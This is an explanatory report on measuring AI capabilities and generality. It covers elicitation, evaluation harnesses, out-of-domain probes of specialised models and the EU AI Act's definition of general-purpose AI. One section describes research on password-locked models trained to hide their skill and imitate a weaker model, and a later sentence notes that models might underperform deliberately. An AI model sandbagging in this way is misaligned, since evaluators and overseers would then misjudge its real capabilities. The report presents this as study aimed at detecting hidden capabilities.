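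In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. If so, the low-effort score reflects where the model wrote its reasoning more than how well it could play.

Mixing the harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

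### Does the harness belong to the model?

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings people use in practice. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its own products. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It now publishes both scores. The Next Web is more critical, arguing that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. It adds that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. But it acknowledges that OpenAI's settings are documented features that any developer can use.

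Harding and Sharadin count whatever testers keep the same in every evaluation of a model as part of the model, and whatever testers vary as a background condition. ARC Prize varied the harness, the software around the model, so by this rule both scores are evidence about one model. However, Harding and Sharadin also hold that very complex software around a model creates a new system, so the rule does not cover every harness.

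A more useful test, drawn from the dictionary example, is whether the harness supplies the skill in question. OpenAI's settings preserve only what the model has already seen and worked out, and contain nothing about the games. Astra's results with them are therefore good evidence that it had a capability the standard harness obscured. The Duke University harness supplied strategies that suited some games and not others, so success with it is much weaker evidence about the model.

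Giving every model the same harness can also be unfair, since one model may depend more than another on its earlier reasoning. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions that suit it best, but a company with more money can search longer for them. A buyer should look at scores in the set-up they will use. To show that a model *cannot* do something, a tester needs the most favourable set-up that does not give the answer away.

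### Where elicitation ends and teaching begins

Almost any system could learn almost anything with enough training, so success after training does not show that the capability was there before. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define elicitation as training that increases the frequency of behaviour the model could already produce within a realistic budget, and creation as training that makes new behaviour possible within that budget.

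The limit on attempts is essential because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while one that solves it once in a million attempts has a 0.01% chance. Li and Liu also describe behaviour that a model can reach only through a series of unlikely steps, which they say lies behind "barriers".

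They use a formula for training with rewards to show how elicitation can look like a new skill. When the training penalises departures from the original model, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

Here R is the reward for an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. This raises a success rate of 1% to 60%, which would look like a breakthrough on a benchmark, but it raises a rate of one in a million to only 0.015%.

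The line between having a capability and lacking it depends on how many attempts the tester can make, as Li and Liu accept. A tester who can make a million attempts could find a success that occurs once in a million. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses two thresholds: a probability of success so close to zero that success is practically impossible, and a higher one above which the model solves the task reliably. This usefully leaves a middle region of occasional success, where it would be misleading to say either that the model has the capability or that it lacks it.

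Another approach measures how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the link between prediction and compression described earlier, by which labels that a model predicts well take fewer bits to store. At each step of training, the model predicts the next label before seeing it. The tester adds up the costs in bits over n examples and subtracts what n new labels would cost the finished model:

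information absorbed = total cost during training − n × average cost after training

The table shows three invented cases with 100 four-option questions, where a blind guess has a loss of 2 bits. In the first case, the model reaches its final loss of 0.2 bits per label after one example. In the second, the loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 over the whole training set. In the third, the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn.

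| Case | Cost during training | Cost of 100 new labels afterwards | Information absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited by one example | 21.8 bits | 20 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Taught gradually | 110 bits | 20 bits | 90 bits |
| Random labels | 200 bits | 200 bits | 0 bits |

The elicited and taught models end up equally good, so they can't be distinguished by their final scores, but the taught model absorbed 50 times as much information. As the training set grows, Donoway and colleagues also expect the information absorbed per example to fall from the start in elicitation, but in teaching it may rise first, because the model has to learn several parts of a skill before any of them is much use.

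Researchers also report that when they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in advance, a task that had looked like teaching looked more like elicitation and required 10 to 100 times less information, which supports this interpretation. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast across several model families and kinds of task, and a single example was sometimes enough for a model to reach much of its best performance. The measure depends on the training method, so two results are comparable only if the testers trained both models in the same way. So far, it covers only training on labelled examples.

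A simpler control is to give the same training to a model that certainly lacks the capability, either a much weaker model or a network of the same design with random starting values. Suppose training on 500 examples raises a transcription model's score at translation from 2% to 60%. If a random network reaches only 3% after the same training, the examples alone cannot explain the gain, but if it reaches 55%, they explain nearly all of it.

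Even a large difference shows only that the transcription model started with an advantage. It might have been able to translate already, or it might have known many words in both languages and needed the examples to learn how they correspond. Harding and Sharadin regard success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if prompts alone can elicit it, which excludes anything that only fine-tuning would bring out. The dispute matters less if the tester reports how much fine-tuning the score required, for example "60% after 500 examples", because readers can then apply whichever definition they prefer.

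### Hidden capabilities planted on purpose

A tester who fails to find a capability usually can't tell whether it was there. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide capabilities, so they knew the capabilities were there. The models learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, wrote good programs with the password and poor ones without it. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

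For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, including skills locked with a different password.

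The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When trained on solutions from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed below its own hidden level, however many solutions it saw. Training with rewards could recover most of the hidden performance without good solutions, but only if some of the model's initial attempts earned a reward. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable for skills beyond those of the people providing the examples.

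Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025) built models whose hidden capabilities were harder to unlock. Prompting still recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but in the more robust models only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models could not program. Combining elicitation methods improved the results.

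These experiments let researchers test elicitation methods against a known right answer, which they otherwise lack. But a planted capability may be easier to find than a natural one. The experimenters hid it with a short round of training, which another short round may easily undo. The researchers who looked for it also knew which skill to look for, unlike someone testing a transcription model for unexpected abilities.

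### Equal training before testing

Ordinary benchmark scores reflect both what a model could do and how well its developer prepared it for the test. To separate the two, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 language models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning them on that benchmark's training examples. They then compared the resulting rankings with those from ordinary testing.

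Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test, had ranked models very differently from the other benchmarks, but its average τ with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

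The first principal component, the single number per model that best summarises the scores, accounted for 70% of the variation before the training and 86% after it. Among Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93%. Much of the apparent specialisation in these models was therefore due to unequal preparation. This lends some support to the "deep" world described earlier, in which success on many tasks depends on one underlying ability.

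Fine-tuning could have created the new ranking instead of revealing it, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether any measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted it. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, rankings by how well they predicted new web text before fine-tuning agreed well with later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78. For models with instruction training, the average was only 0.51. The result for base models suggests that most of the differences existed before fine-tuning.

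Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used the same method to study "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Most of these jumps disappeared when every model received the same training on the task. The smaller models had apparently failed partly because they were unprepared for that kind of test.

Equal training is not always practical. Many newer benchmarks have no training examples, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no training set and reports that it brought the rankings on two mathematics tests much closer together.

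The results also can't be extended to narrow systems such as chess engines, because all 61 models were language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The rankings compare the models with each other but don't establish whether any of them is good enough. Each benchmark supplied at least 1,000 training examples, enough to teach the models something as well as elicit what they could already do. The study measures potential after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting alongside ordinary scores.

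### From failed tests to "narrow"

Someone who calls a system narrow because it failed tests outside its field is relying on an argument like this:

1. The system failed in every task family tested outside its field, and those families were a fair sample of the ones that matter.
2. The elicitation was good enough to reveal a capability if the system had one.
3. Nobody who obtains the system can cheaply add the missing capabilities.
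4. Therefore the system is narrow and will stay narrow in use.

The argument is valid in outline, but each premise is hard to establish.

**The sample.** As with measures of breadth, a random sample is the best basis for conclusions about the rest of the list. If a system can do a share p of the families on a list, the chance that it fails in all of 60 randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

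p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the system fails all 60, the tester can be 95% confident that it can do at most about 5% of the families on the list. On a list of 400 families, that could still be 20, and even one could be dangerous.

The calculation treats the 60 results as independent. If the sample consists of 12 groups of five closely related families, and a system always passes or fails a whole group together, there are only 12 independent results and the bound rises to 22%. Adding more families from the same few fields therefore gives a tester little new information.

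The 5% bound also assumes that the tests reveal every capability the system has. If they bring out only a third of its latent capabilities, a randomly chosen family produces a pass with probability p/3. The 60 failures then show that p/3 is at most 4.9%, so p could be as high as about 15%, or 60 of the 400 families on the list. To bring the bound back to 5%, the tester would need to test about 180 families instead of 60.

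To estimate that third, a tester could plant 30 hidden skills in copies of the model and count how many the chosen methods recover. If they recover ten, the estimated recovery rate is about a third, but with so few skills the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 53%. At 17%, the bound on p would be 28%. The estimate also assumes that natural capabilities are about as easy to find as planted ones.

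A more serious problem is that elicitation failures tend to share a cause. A harness that discards the model's reasoning will hide its capability in every task that takes many steps, and testing more of those tasks in the same harness will not help. The 60 failures then give no evidence about whether the model can do such tasks, even if the average recovery rate is favourable. Testers can reduce this risk by varying the harness, the prompts and the kind of training across the sample. Some models might also underperform deliberately, which would make failure even weaker evidence that a capability is missing.

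**Later adaptation.** People who can download a system's parameters and fine-tune them have far more ways to add a capability than users who can only send prompts. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information and the resources needed are easier to predict. A system that fails every test on the day of release could therefore gain new uses soon afterwards, as some specialised models have.

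Like the definitions of general-purpose AI discussed earlier, the premise needs a budget for adaptation, such as 1,000 examples and $500 of computing per task family. A tester can then check the premise by fine-tuning the system within that budget on each sampled family, and giving the same training to a network of the same design with random starting weights. If only the system passes, its earlier training helped it learn that family, and its first failures understated what people could do with it. If neither passes, the claim that the system is narrow holds for that family and budget.

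## Testing systems outside the domain they were built for

To show that a specialised system is narrow, a tester needs an out-of-domain probe, which is a test on tasks outside the field the system was built for. Many specialised systems cannot accept such tasks as input. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, takes in sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and returns the positions of atoms. It has no input for a photograph or a French sentence. To test such a system, the tester has to translate the task into the system's format and translate the output back.

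### Encoding, readout and control

The tester first writes the foreign task in a form the system accepts, which is called the encoding. The system runs as usual, and a rule called the readout turns its output into an answer. If F is whatever the system normally computes, the answer is:

answer = readout(F(encoding(question)))

A tester who encodes questions as inputs for a system can build the answers into the encoding. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a chess engine can add. The tester numbers the 64 squares from 0 to 63 and, for each sum, finds a position in which the engine's best move lands on the square with the right total. The engine gets every sum right, but only because the tester worked out each total to choose the position. A fair encoding applies one rule to every question and works on questions whose answers the tester did not use. Even then, the rule may contain thousands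 of numbers that a computer tuned on worked examples, and the skill may lie in those numbers rather than in the system.

The usual control, as with fine-tuning, is to repeat the test on a network of the same design with random, untrained parameters. Only the trained network's lead over the untrained one is evidence that the earlier training helped. Researchers must tune any adjustable part of the probe separately for each network, because settings that suit one may not suit the other.

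### Image classifiers that count squares

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, gave new tasks to six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, without changing anything inside the networks. For a counting task, they put a small image containing one to ten white squares in the middle of a larger picture and filled the border with coloured pixels. They interpreted the first ten ImageNet categories as the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

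A computer adjusted the colours of the frame until the network gave the right answers on training examples. The same frame then surrounded every new image, and the networks counted correctly 97.6% to 99.99% of the time. With other frames, they read handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten classes with 59% to 69% accuracy.

The frame for the counting task has about 264,000 adjustable numbers, so the frame itself could hold much of the skill. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues ran the digit task on six untrained networks. Five scored between 10% and 45%, where guessing gets about 10%, and the sixth scored 93%. They concluded that the original training matters, but added that the untrained networks might have failed for a simple reason such as badly scaled parameters.

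That suspicion was largely right. The networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has none, so these layers do nothing. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) ran 50 images of random noise through each untrained network so that the layers could record averages, then kept the network fixed and tuned only the input. The table shows accuracy on digits for the four networks in both studies.

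| Network | Trained (2018) | Untrained (2018) | Untrained, normalisation set (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

For ResNet V2 101, the apparent benefit of training shrinks from 79 points to 6. The comparison is rough because Englert and Lazić blended each digit faintly into the whole picture instead of putting a frame around it. They also proved that some simple random networks can be reprogrammed almost perfectly, and that long training on certain kinds of data can leave a network unable to do better than chance on a new task.

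Elsayed and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of the digits, which removed any resemblance to a photograph. The trained networks still scored about 97%, so their knowledge of what things look like could not have contributed much. The digit results mostly show what a flexible network can do with a well-tuned input, and they are poor evidence that a photograph classifier has hidden general abilities.

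### Language models with almost every parameter frozen

A tester can limit how much skill the probe itself learns by giving it fewer adjustable parameters. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the layers that do nearly all of the computing in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained only new input and output layers and a few parameters for position and scaling, about 107,000 parameters out of 124 million, or 0.09%.

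They then compared GPT-2 with a network trained only to fill in hidden digits in strings of zeros and ones, a network trained on images, and an untrained network. The image network had a slightly different design.

| Task | Language | Bit strings | Images | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking where two bit strings differ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reading digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 91.7% |
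| Sorting small photographs | 68.2% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| Evaluating nested expressions | 38.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% | 34.3% |
| Sorting proteins into 1,195 shapes | 12.7% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 9.3% |

The last column shows that the language model's perfect score on bit strings is less remarkable than it would seem on its own. On digits, training on meaningless bit strings helped as much as training on English. The untrained network's 91.7% is also about what a simple linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the pixels, can reach, so the digits task is too easy to reveal much.

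The protein task is more interesting because only language training helped. Lu and colleagues suggest that protein sequences have a kind of grammar. However, the frozen language model scored only 12.7%, and this was the only task on which they tuned its training settings.

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with many learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the parameters. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for nearly everything. Rothermel and colleagues also fixed the nested expressions, because the original software had cut long ones short and dropped closing brackets, making them impossible to solve.

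| Network | Nested expressions | Digits | Small photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Language-trained, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Untrained, then fully trained on the task | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Language-trained, then fully trained on the task | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

With proper tuning, the advantage of frozen GPT-2 over the untrained network fell from 6.3 points to 0.5 on digits, but rose from 2.5 points to 10.5 on photographs fed in one pixel at a time. A poorly tuned comparison can therefore overstate or understate the advantage, but language training did help on these tasks.

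A comparison with training from scratch is needed to judge whether what transfers is useful in practice. On the small photographs, training without GPT-2 reached 77.8%, while using a frozen copy of it reached only 66.3%. Even when all of GPT-2 was retrained, starting from it gave a large benefit only on the pixel-by-pixel task. A specialised model can therefore beat an untrained model of the same design on a task outside its domain without giving its owner any ability they could not get more easily another way.

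### AlphaFold 2 and proteins in pairs

AlphaFold 2 learned from single protein chains, but many proteins work while bound to others in a complex. According to *Evaluation of AlphaFold-Multimer prediction on multi-chain protein complexes*, people realised shortly after AlphaFold 2's release in 2021 that it could help predict complexes if they joined the chains with a flexible linker. A common linker is a run of the amino acid glycine.

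Another encoding joins two chains without adding amino acids. AlphaFold receives a number for each position in a chain, so the user can merge two chains into one and skip 200 numbers between them. If the first chain runs from 1 to 100, the second starts at 301, and AlphaFold treats the two as distant parts of one protein. Chojnowski (2025), in *gapTrick*, traces the idea to social media discussions that took place before DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained on complexes.

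Neither the linker nor the gap is tuned to the right answers. An untrained network would almost never produce a correct structure from them, so the skill must come from AlphaFold's training or from the protein data in its input.

Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson (2022), in *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2*, tested 1,481 pairs of proteins with known structures.

| Method | Pairs with an acceptable prediction |
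|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, default input | 45.0% |
| AlphaFold 2, best input and choice among five attempts | 62.7% |
| AlphaFold-Multimer | 72.2% |
| RoseTTAFold, a similar predictor | 9.6% |
| Conventional docking programs | 21.4% to 35.1% |

AlphaFold 2 beat programs designed to predict how proteins bind to each other, even though those programs started from the shapes the proteins take when bound, which reveal part of the answer. AlphaFold-Multimer did better still, but its training data overlapped with the test data.

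Much of AlphaFold's success with protein pairs seems to come from a signal it already used for single chains. Its input includes related sequences from many species. When two positions touch, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close. Bryant and colleagues added sequences in which both proteins of a pair came from the same species, which made such changes visible across the two chains. This addition alone raised the success rate from 45.0% to 57.8%, and predictions were better where the signal was stronger.

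Shared evolution cannot fully explain AlphaFold's performance, though. In *Harnessing protein folding neural networks for peptide–protein docking*, Tsaban, Varga and colleagues (2022) tested it on peptides, fragments too short to provide useful related sequences. AlphaFold placed nine of 12 peptides with a known binding pattern within 1.5 ångströms of the right position, about the length of a chemical bond, and five of 14 others within 2.5 ångströms. These figures use the best of ten attempts, chosen by comparison with the known structure. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced each peptide with a string of identical amino acids, so AlphaFold was not simply putting any fragment into the nearest groove.

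Tsaban and colleagues see peptide binding as the last step of protein folding. A peptide fills a gap in a protein's surface much as the final piece of a single chain would, and AlphaFold was trained on many such pieces. On this view, predicting the structure of a peptide bound to a protein is close to the task AlphaFold was built for.

The same linker worked badly with other predictors. RoseTTAFold tended to fold it into a ball, probably because it had not learned to recognise unstructured stretches. This failure shows that the encoding did not suit RoseTTAFold, but it is little evidence of how well RoseTTAFold can predict binding. *Protein–Peptide Docking with ESMFold Language Model* reports that ESMFold, another structure predictor, produced acceptable structures for 23 of 112 complexes with a linker, compared with 66 for AlphaFold-Multimer.

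AlphaFold 2's results on related questions were mixed. In *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*, it identified how many copies of a protein join together in 71 of 87 cases, but in only seven of the 13 cases where the answer was four. *Elucidation of protein function using computational docking and hotspot analysis* describes an enzyme and its inhibitor that AlphaFold put together wrongly with the 200-number gap. A docking program got the complex right using AlphaFold's models of the separate chains, so AlphaFold had predicted the shapes but not how they fit. Narrowe and Elofsson (2026), in *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold*, still found difficulty with proteins that pair with a copy of themselves. With 1% false alarms allowed, AlphaFold recognised only 22% of these, compared with 81% of pairs of different proteins that bind.

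Chojnowski's newer method shows how an encoding can give away an answer for good practical reasons. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 62% of a set of weakly bound complexes, while the old single-chain networks reached 82% when they also received a rough template. He made each template from the correct structure by shifting every chain up to 5 ångströms and turning it up to 30 degrees. The method is useful because these templates imitate the blurry laboratory data that a biologist might have, but it would show almost nothing about what AlphaFold 2 can do alone.

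### Rules spelled out in DNA

Evo 2 is a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked whether it could infer an abstract, non-biological rule from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and researchers had seen it mainly in language models.

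The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, such as "flip every bit" or "reverse the order". For each trial they picked two DNA letters at random to stand for 0 and 1 and a third to separate the examples. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, flipping every bit turns ACACCCAA into CACAAACC. They gave Evo 2 between one and 128 solved examples, and it then had to complete a new one with all eight letters correct.

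Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters both passed 40%. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of language models that did the same tasks with digits in place of DNA letters, reached nearly 35%.

Breslow and colleagues compared the models with a program that always guesses the most common output among the examples. A stronger baseline would copy the output of the most similar example. There are only 256 possible strings, so 128 examples cover half of them, and usually at least one example differs from the new string by a single bit. If the rule depends on just one bit, copying is right about seven times in eight. But copying always fails when the rule is to flip every bit or to repeat the string unchanged. The largest Evo 2 model got each of those rules right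 in five of eight trials, so it must have picked up something about the rule itself.

An untrained control matters less here than it did for the image classifiers, because the probe has no tuned parts. A network that printed random DNA letters would match an eight-letter answer about once in 65,000 attempts. A more informative control would be a network of the same design trained on artificial repetitive sequences. If that network did equally well, the ability would come from practice at continuing patterns and would not require real genomes. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that Evo 2 may have an advantage because it was trained only on long sequences of a few repeated letters.

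Qwen3's performance also depends heavily on the encoding. It repeated a string unchanged in only one of eight trials, although it learns this task easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the experiment as proof that Evo 2 can learn in context, not that it does so better than a language model.

### Whether specialised models widen as they grow

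The Evo 2 results are a small test of whether a specialised model becomes more general with size. Accuracy jumped between the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, then barely changed at 40 billion, even though the largest version also trained on almost four times as much data as the 7-billion version. Qwen3's accuracy, by contrast, kept rising with size. Evo 2's early jump is hard to attribute to size alone, because the 1-billion version had less than half the training data of the 7-billion version and was trained to handle much shorter sequences.

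Language models show a clearer trend with size. Lu and colleagues raised frozen GPT-2's score on small photographs from 68.2% to 72.1% by using a version with 36 layers instead of 12. When Rothermel and colleagues trained whole networks, larger ones did better on all four tasks if they had first been trained on language, but on only one if they had started from random parameters. Similarly, in the compression experiment described earlier, only large text models could compress images and speech.

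Three sizes of one genome model cannot establish a rule for scientific models in general. An average score that rises with size also doesn't necessarily mean greater breadth, because a larger model may just be better at rules that the smaller ones could already partly follow. To learn whether models in a family become more general as they get larger, a tester should train every size on the same data and report how many task families from outside the training domain each one passes at a fixed standard.

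### A language model in charge of a robot

General models can also be tested outside their usual domain. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, moving a chess piece to give checkmate and loading a washing machine. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

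GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra had perfect scores at playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All the models walked to their goal in every navigation episode. But across 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

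The main difference from the earlier probes is that the language models translated the task themselves. They received a short description of the goal and wrote code to turn camera images into movements, whereas in those probes researchers had to devise the frame around the squares, the gap between proteins, and the DNA alphabet. This is much better evidence of breadth, because a user with a new task would not have to invent an encoding first.

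The interface can still supply part of the skill. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already knows how to move. If such a controller keeps a humanoid upright, a perfect walking record is partly due to the controller. It is therefore useful to test a weaker model with the same interface. Sol had the same robot and practice as Astra, so Astra's 20 extra successes must reflect a difference between the models or luck.

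Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every dedicated robot-control system in its index, although the best system reliably completes only 43% of the tasks in the five benchmarks the index has tracked longest. Robot control isn't completely new to language models, however, since their training text presumably includes plenty of robotics code.

### Reusable computation or a near extension

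There are two plausible explanations when a specialised model succeeds at tasks outside its field. Training on enough data from one field may produce mechanisms that work on almost anything, such as ways of comparing distant parts of an input. In that case, the model is more general than ordinary tests show. Alternatively, the tasks may seem unrelated to the model's field but require only what it already does there, applied to slightly different material.

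AlphaFold's success with complexes is best explained as a near extension. The physics and the evolutionary clue are the same, and the new task amounts to folding across a break in the chain. This success adds a valuable task family within structural biology, but gives no reason to expect success at anything else. Evo 2 is the best case for reusable computation, because flipping bits has no biological meaning and the probe contained no tuned parts. But the ability is weak, and at a pass mark of 80% Evo 2 would fail most of the 100 rules. Frozen GPT-2 falls between these cases. It has a real advantage over untrained networks, but the advantage is usually too small to be useful in practice.

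A better experiment would measure how the advantage over an untrained network changes as tasks get further from the model's field. The table gives invented results for a protein predictor, in percentage points.

| Task | Advantage if near extension | Advantage if reusable computation |
|---|---|---|
| Two proteins bound together | 40 | 40 |
| The shape of an RNA molecule | 15 | 30 |
| Finding the shortest route on a map | 0 | 25 |
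| Sorting a list of numbers | 0 | 25 |

Both explanations predict success on protein complexes, the nearest task, so testers need the distant tasks to decide between them. They would need to choose these tasks at random from a list before seeing any results, because a search through hundreds of tasks will turn up a few that work by chance. They would also have to give both networks equally small probes, the same examples and equally careful tuning.

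It would help to include another network of the same design trained only on something trivial, like the bit-string network of Lu and colleagues. If it matched the protein predictor on the distant tasks, the predictor's advantage would be a side effect of almost any training. Counting that as breadth would make nearly every trained network broad, so the label would no longer distinguish between systems. If the protein predictor stayed well ahead on the distant tasks and also reached a useful standard there, it would be wrong to keep calling it narrow.

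## Drawing a legal line between narrow and general models

A regulator needs a yes-or-no answer to whether a model is general, but the measures described so far give numbers and profiles. Someone has to decide how much generality is enough, which tests count and what to do when the evidence is unclear. The European Union (EU) has begun to make these decisions in detail. Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, require the same decisions with higher stakes.

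### The European definition and its indicator

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Companies that sell such models in Europe must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties don't apply to narrow models.

The Act sets no minimum number of tasks and no standard of competence. As a rough guide, one of its recitals (the explanatory notes that come before a European law's articles) states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data mostly without human labels, should count as general.

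The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply the definition. The Commission decided that a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible, and it wanted conditions that companies could check easily. It therefore presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

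A common estimate of the number of operations is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations when trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters reaches it at about 1.7 trillion. The Commission favors this measure because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, did not represent the models the law was meant to cover.

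The type of output matters because, in the Commission's view, a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses, but the Commission includes them because they can produce varied images and videos.

A model's capabilities override the indicator. A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can do only a few tasks, and a model that does not meet them is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

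### The Commission's examples

The Commission illustrates the rule with ten imaginary models. For its results on the specialised ones, it assumes that each can competently do only the job it was trained for.

| Model | Training operations | What the indicator suggests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of writing | 10²⁴ | general | probably general |
| Text model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | not general | not general |
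| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | general | not general |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ | general | not general |
| Sharpening low-resolution images | 10²⁴ | general | not general |
| Filling in damaged images | 10²⁴ | general | not general |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | general | not general |
| Sound effects, with poor-quality speech | 10²⁴ | general | not general |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | not general | not general |
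| Weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | not general | not general |

The indicator misclassifies six of the nine models that the Commission excludes. The Commission also seems to misapply its own rule to two of the six, the image sharpener and the image restorer. Both start from a picture rather than from text, so a strict reading of the indicator, which covers generating images from text, would already exclude them.

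The examples show how the Commission would classify a model whose abilities are already known, but not how to establish what those abilities are. The large transcription model, for instance, is narrow if it can only transcribe speech. Checking that would take the kind of search described in the last two sections, with varied tasks, good elicitation and a control. The guidelines also allow for a model that falls below the threshold but is still general, though none of the examples is such a model.

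The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model may be general even if it works with only one type of data, or if its developer has tuned it to be especially good at one task. A chatbot fine-tuned to transcribe medical dictation could therefore remain a general-purpose model, while a model trained only to transcribe would not be one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calls the classification vague, probably on purpose, and concludes that companies still have to assess their models' capabilities closely.

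### Testing four cognitive domains

The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks later. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of how that might work. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide exactly what to test, including the model's types of input and output and any tools it may use.
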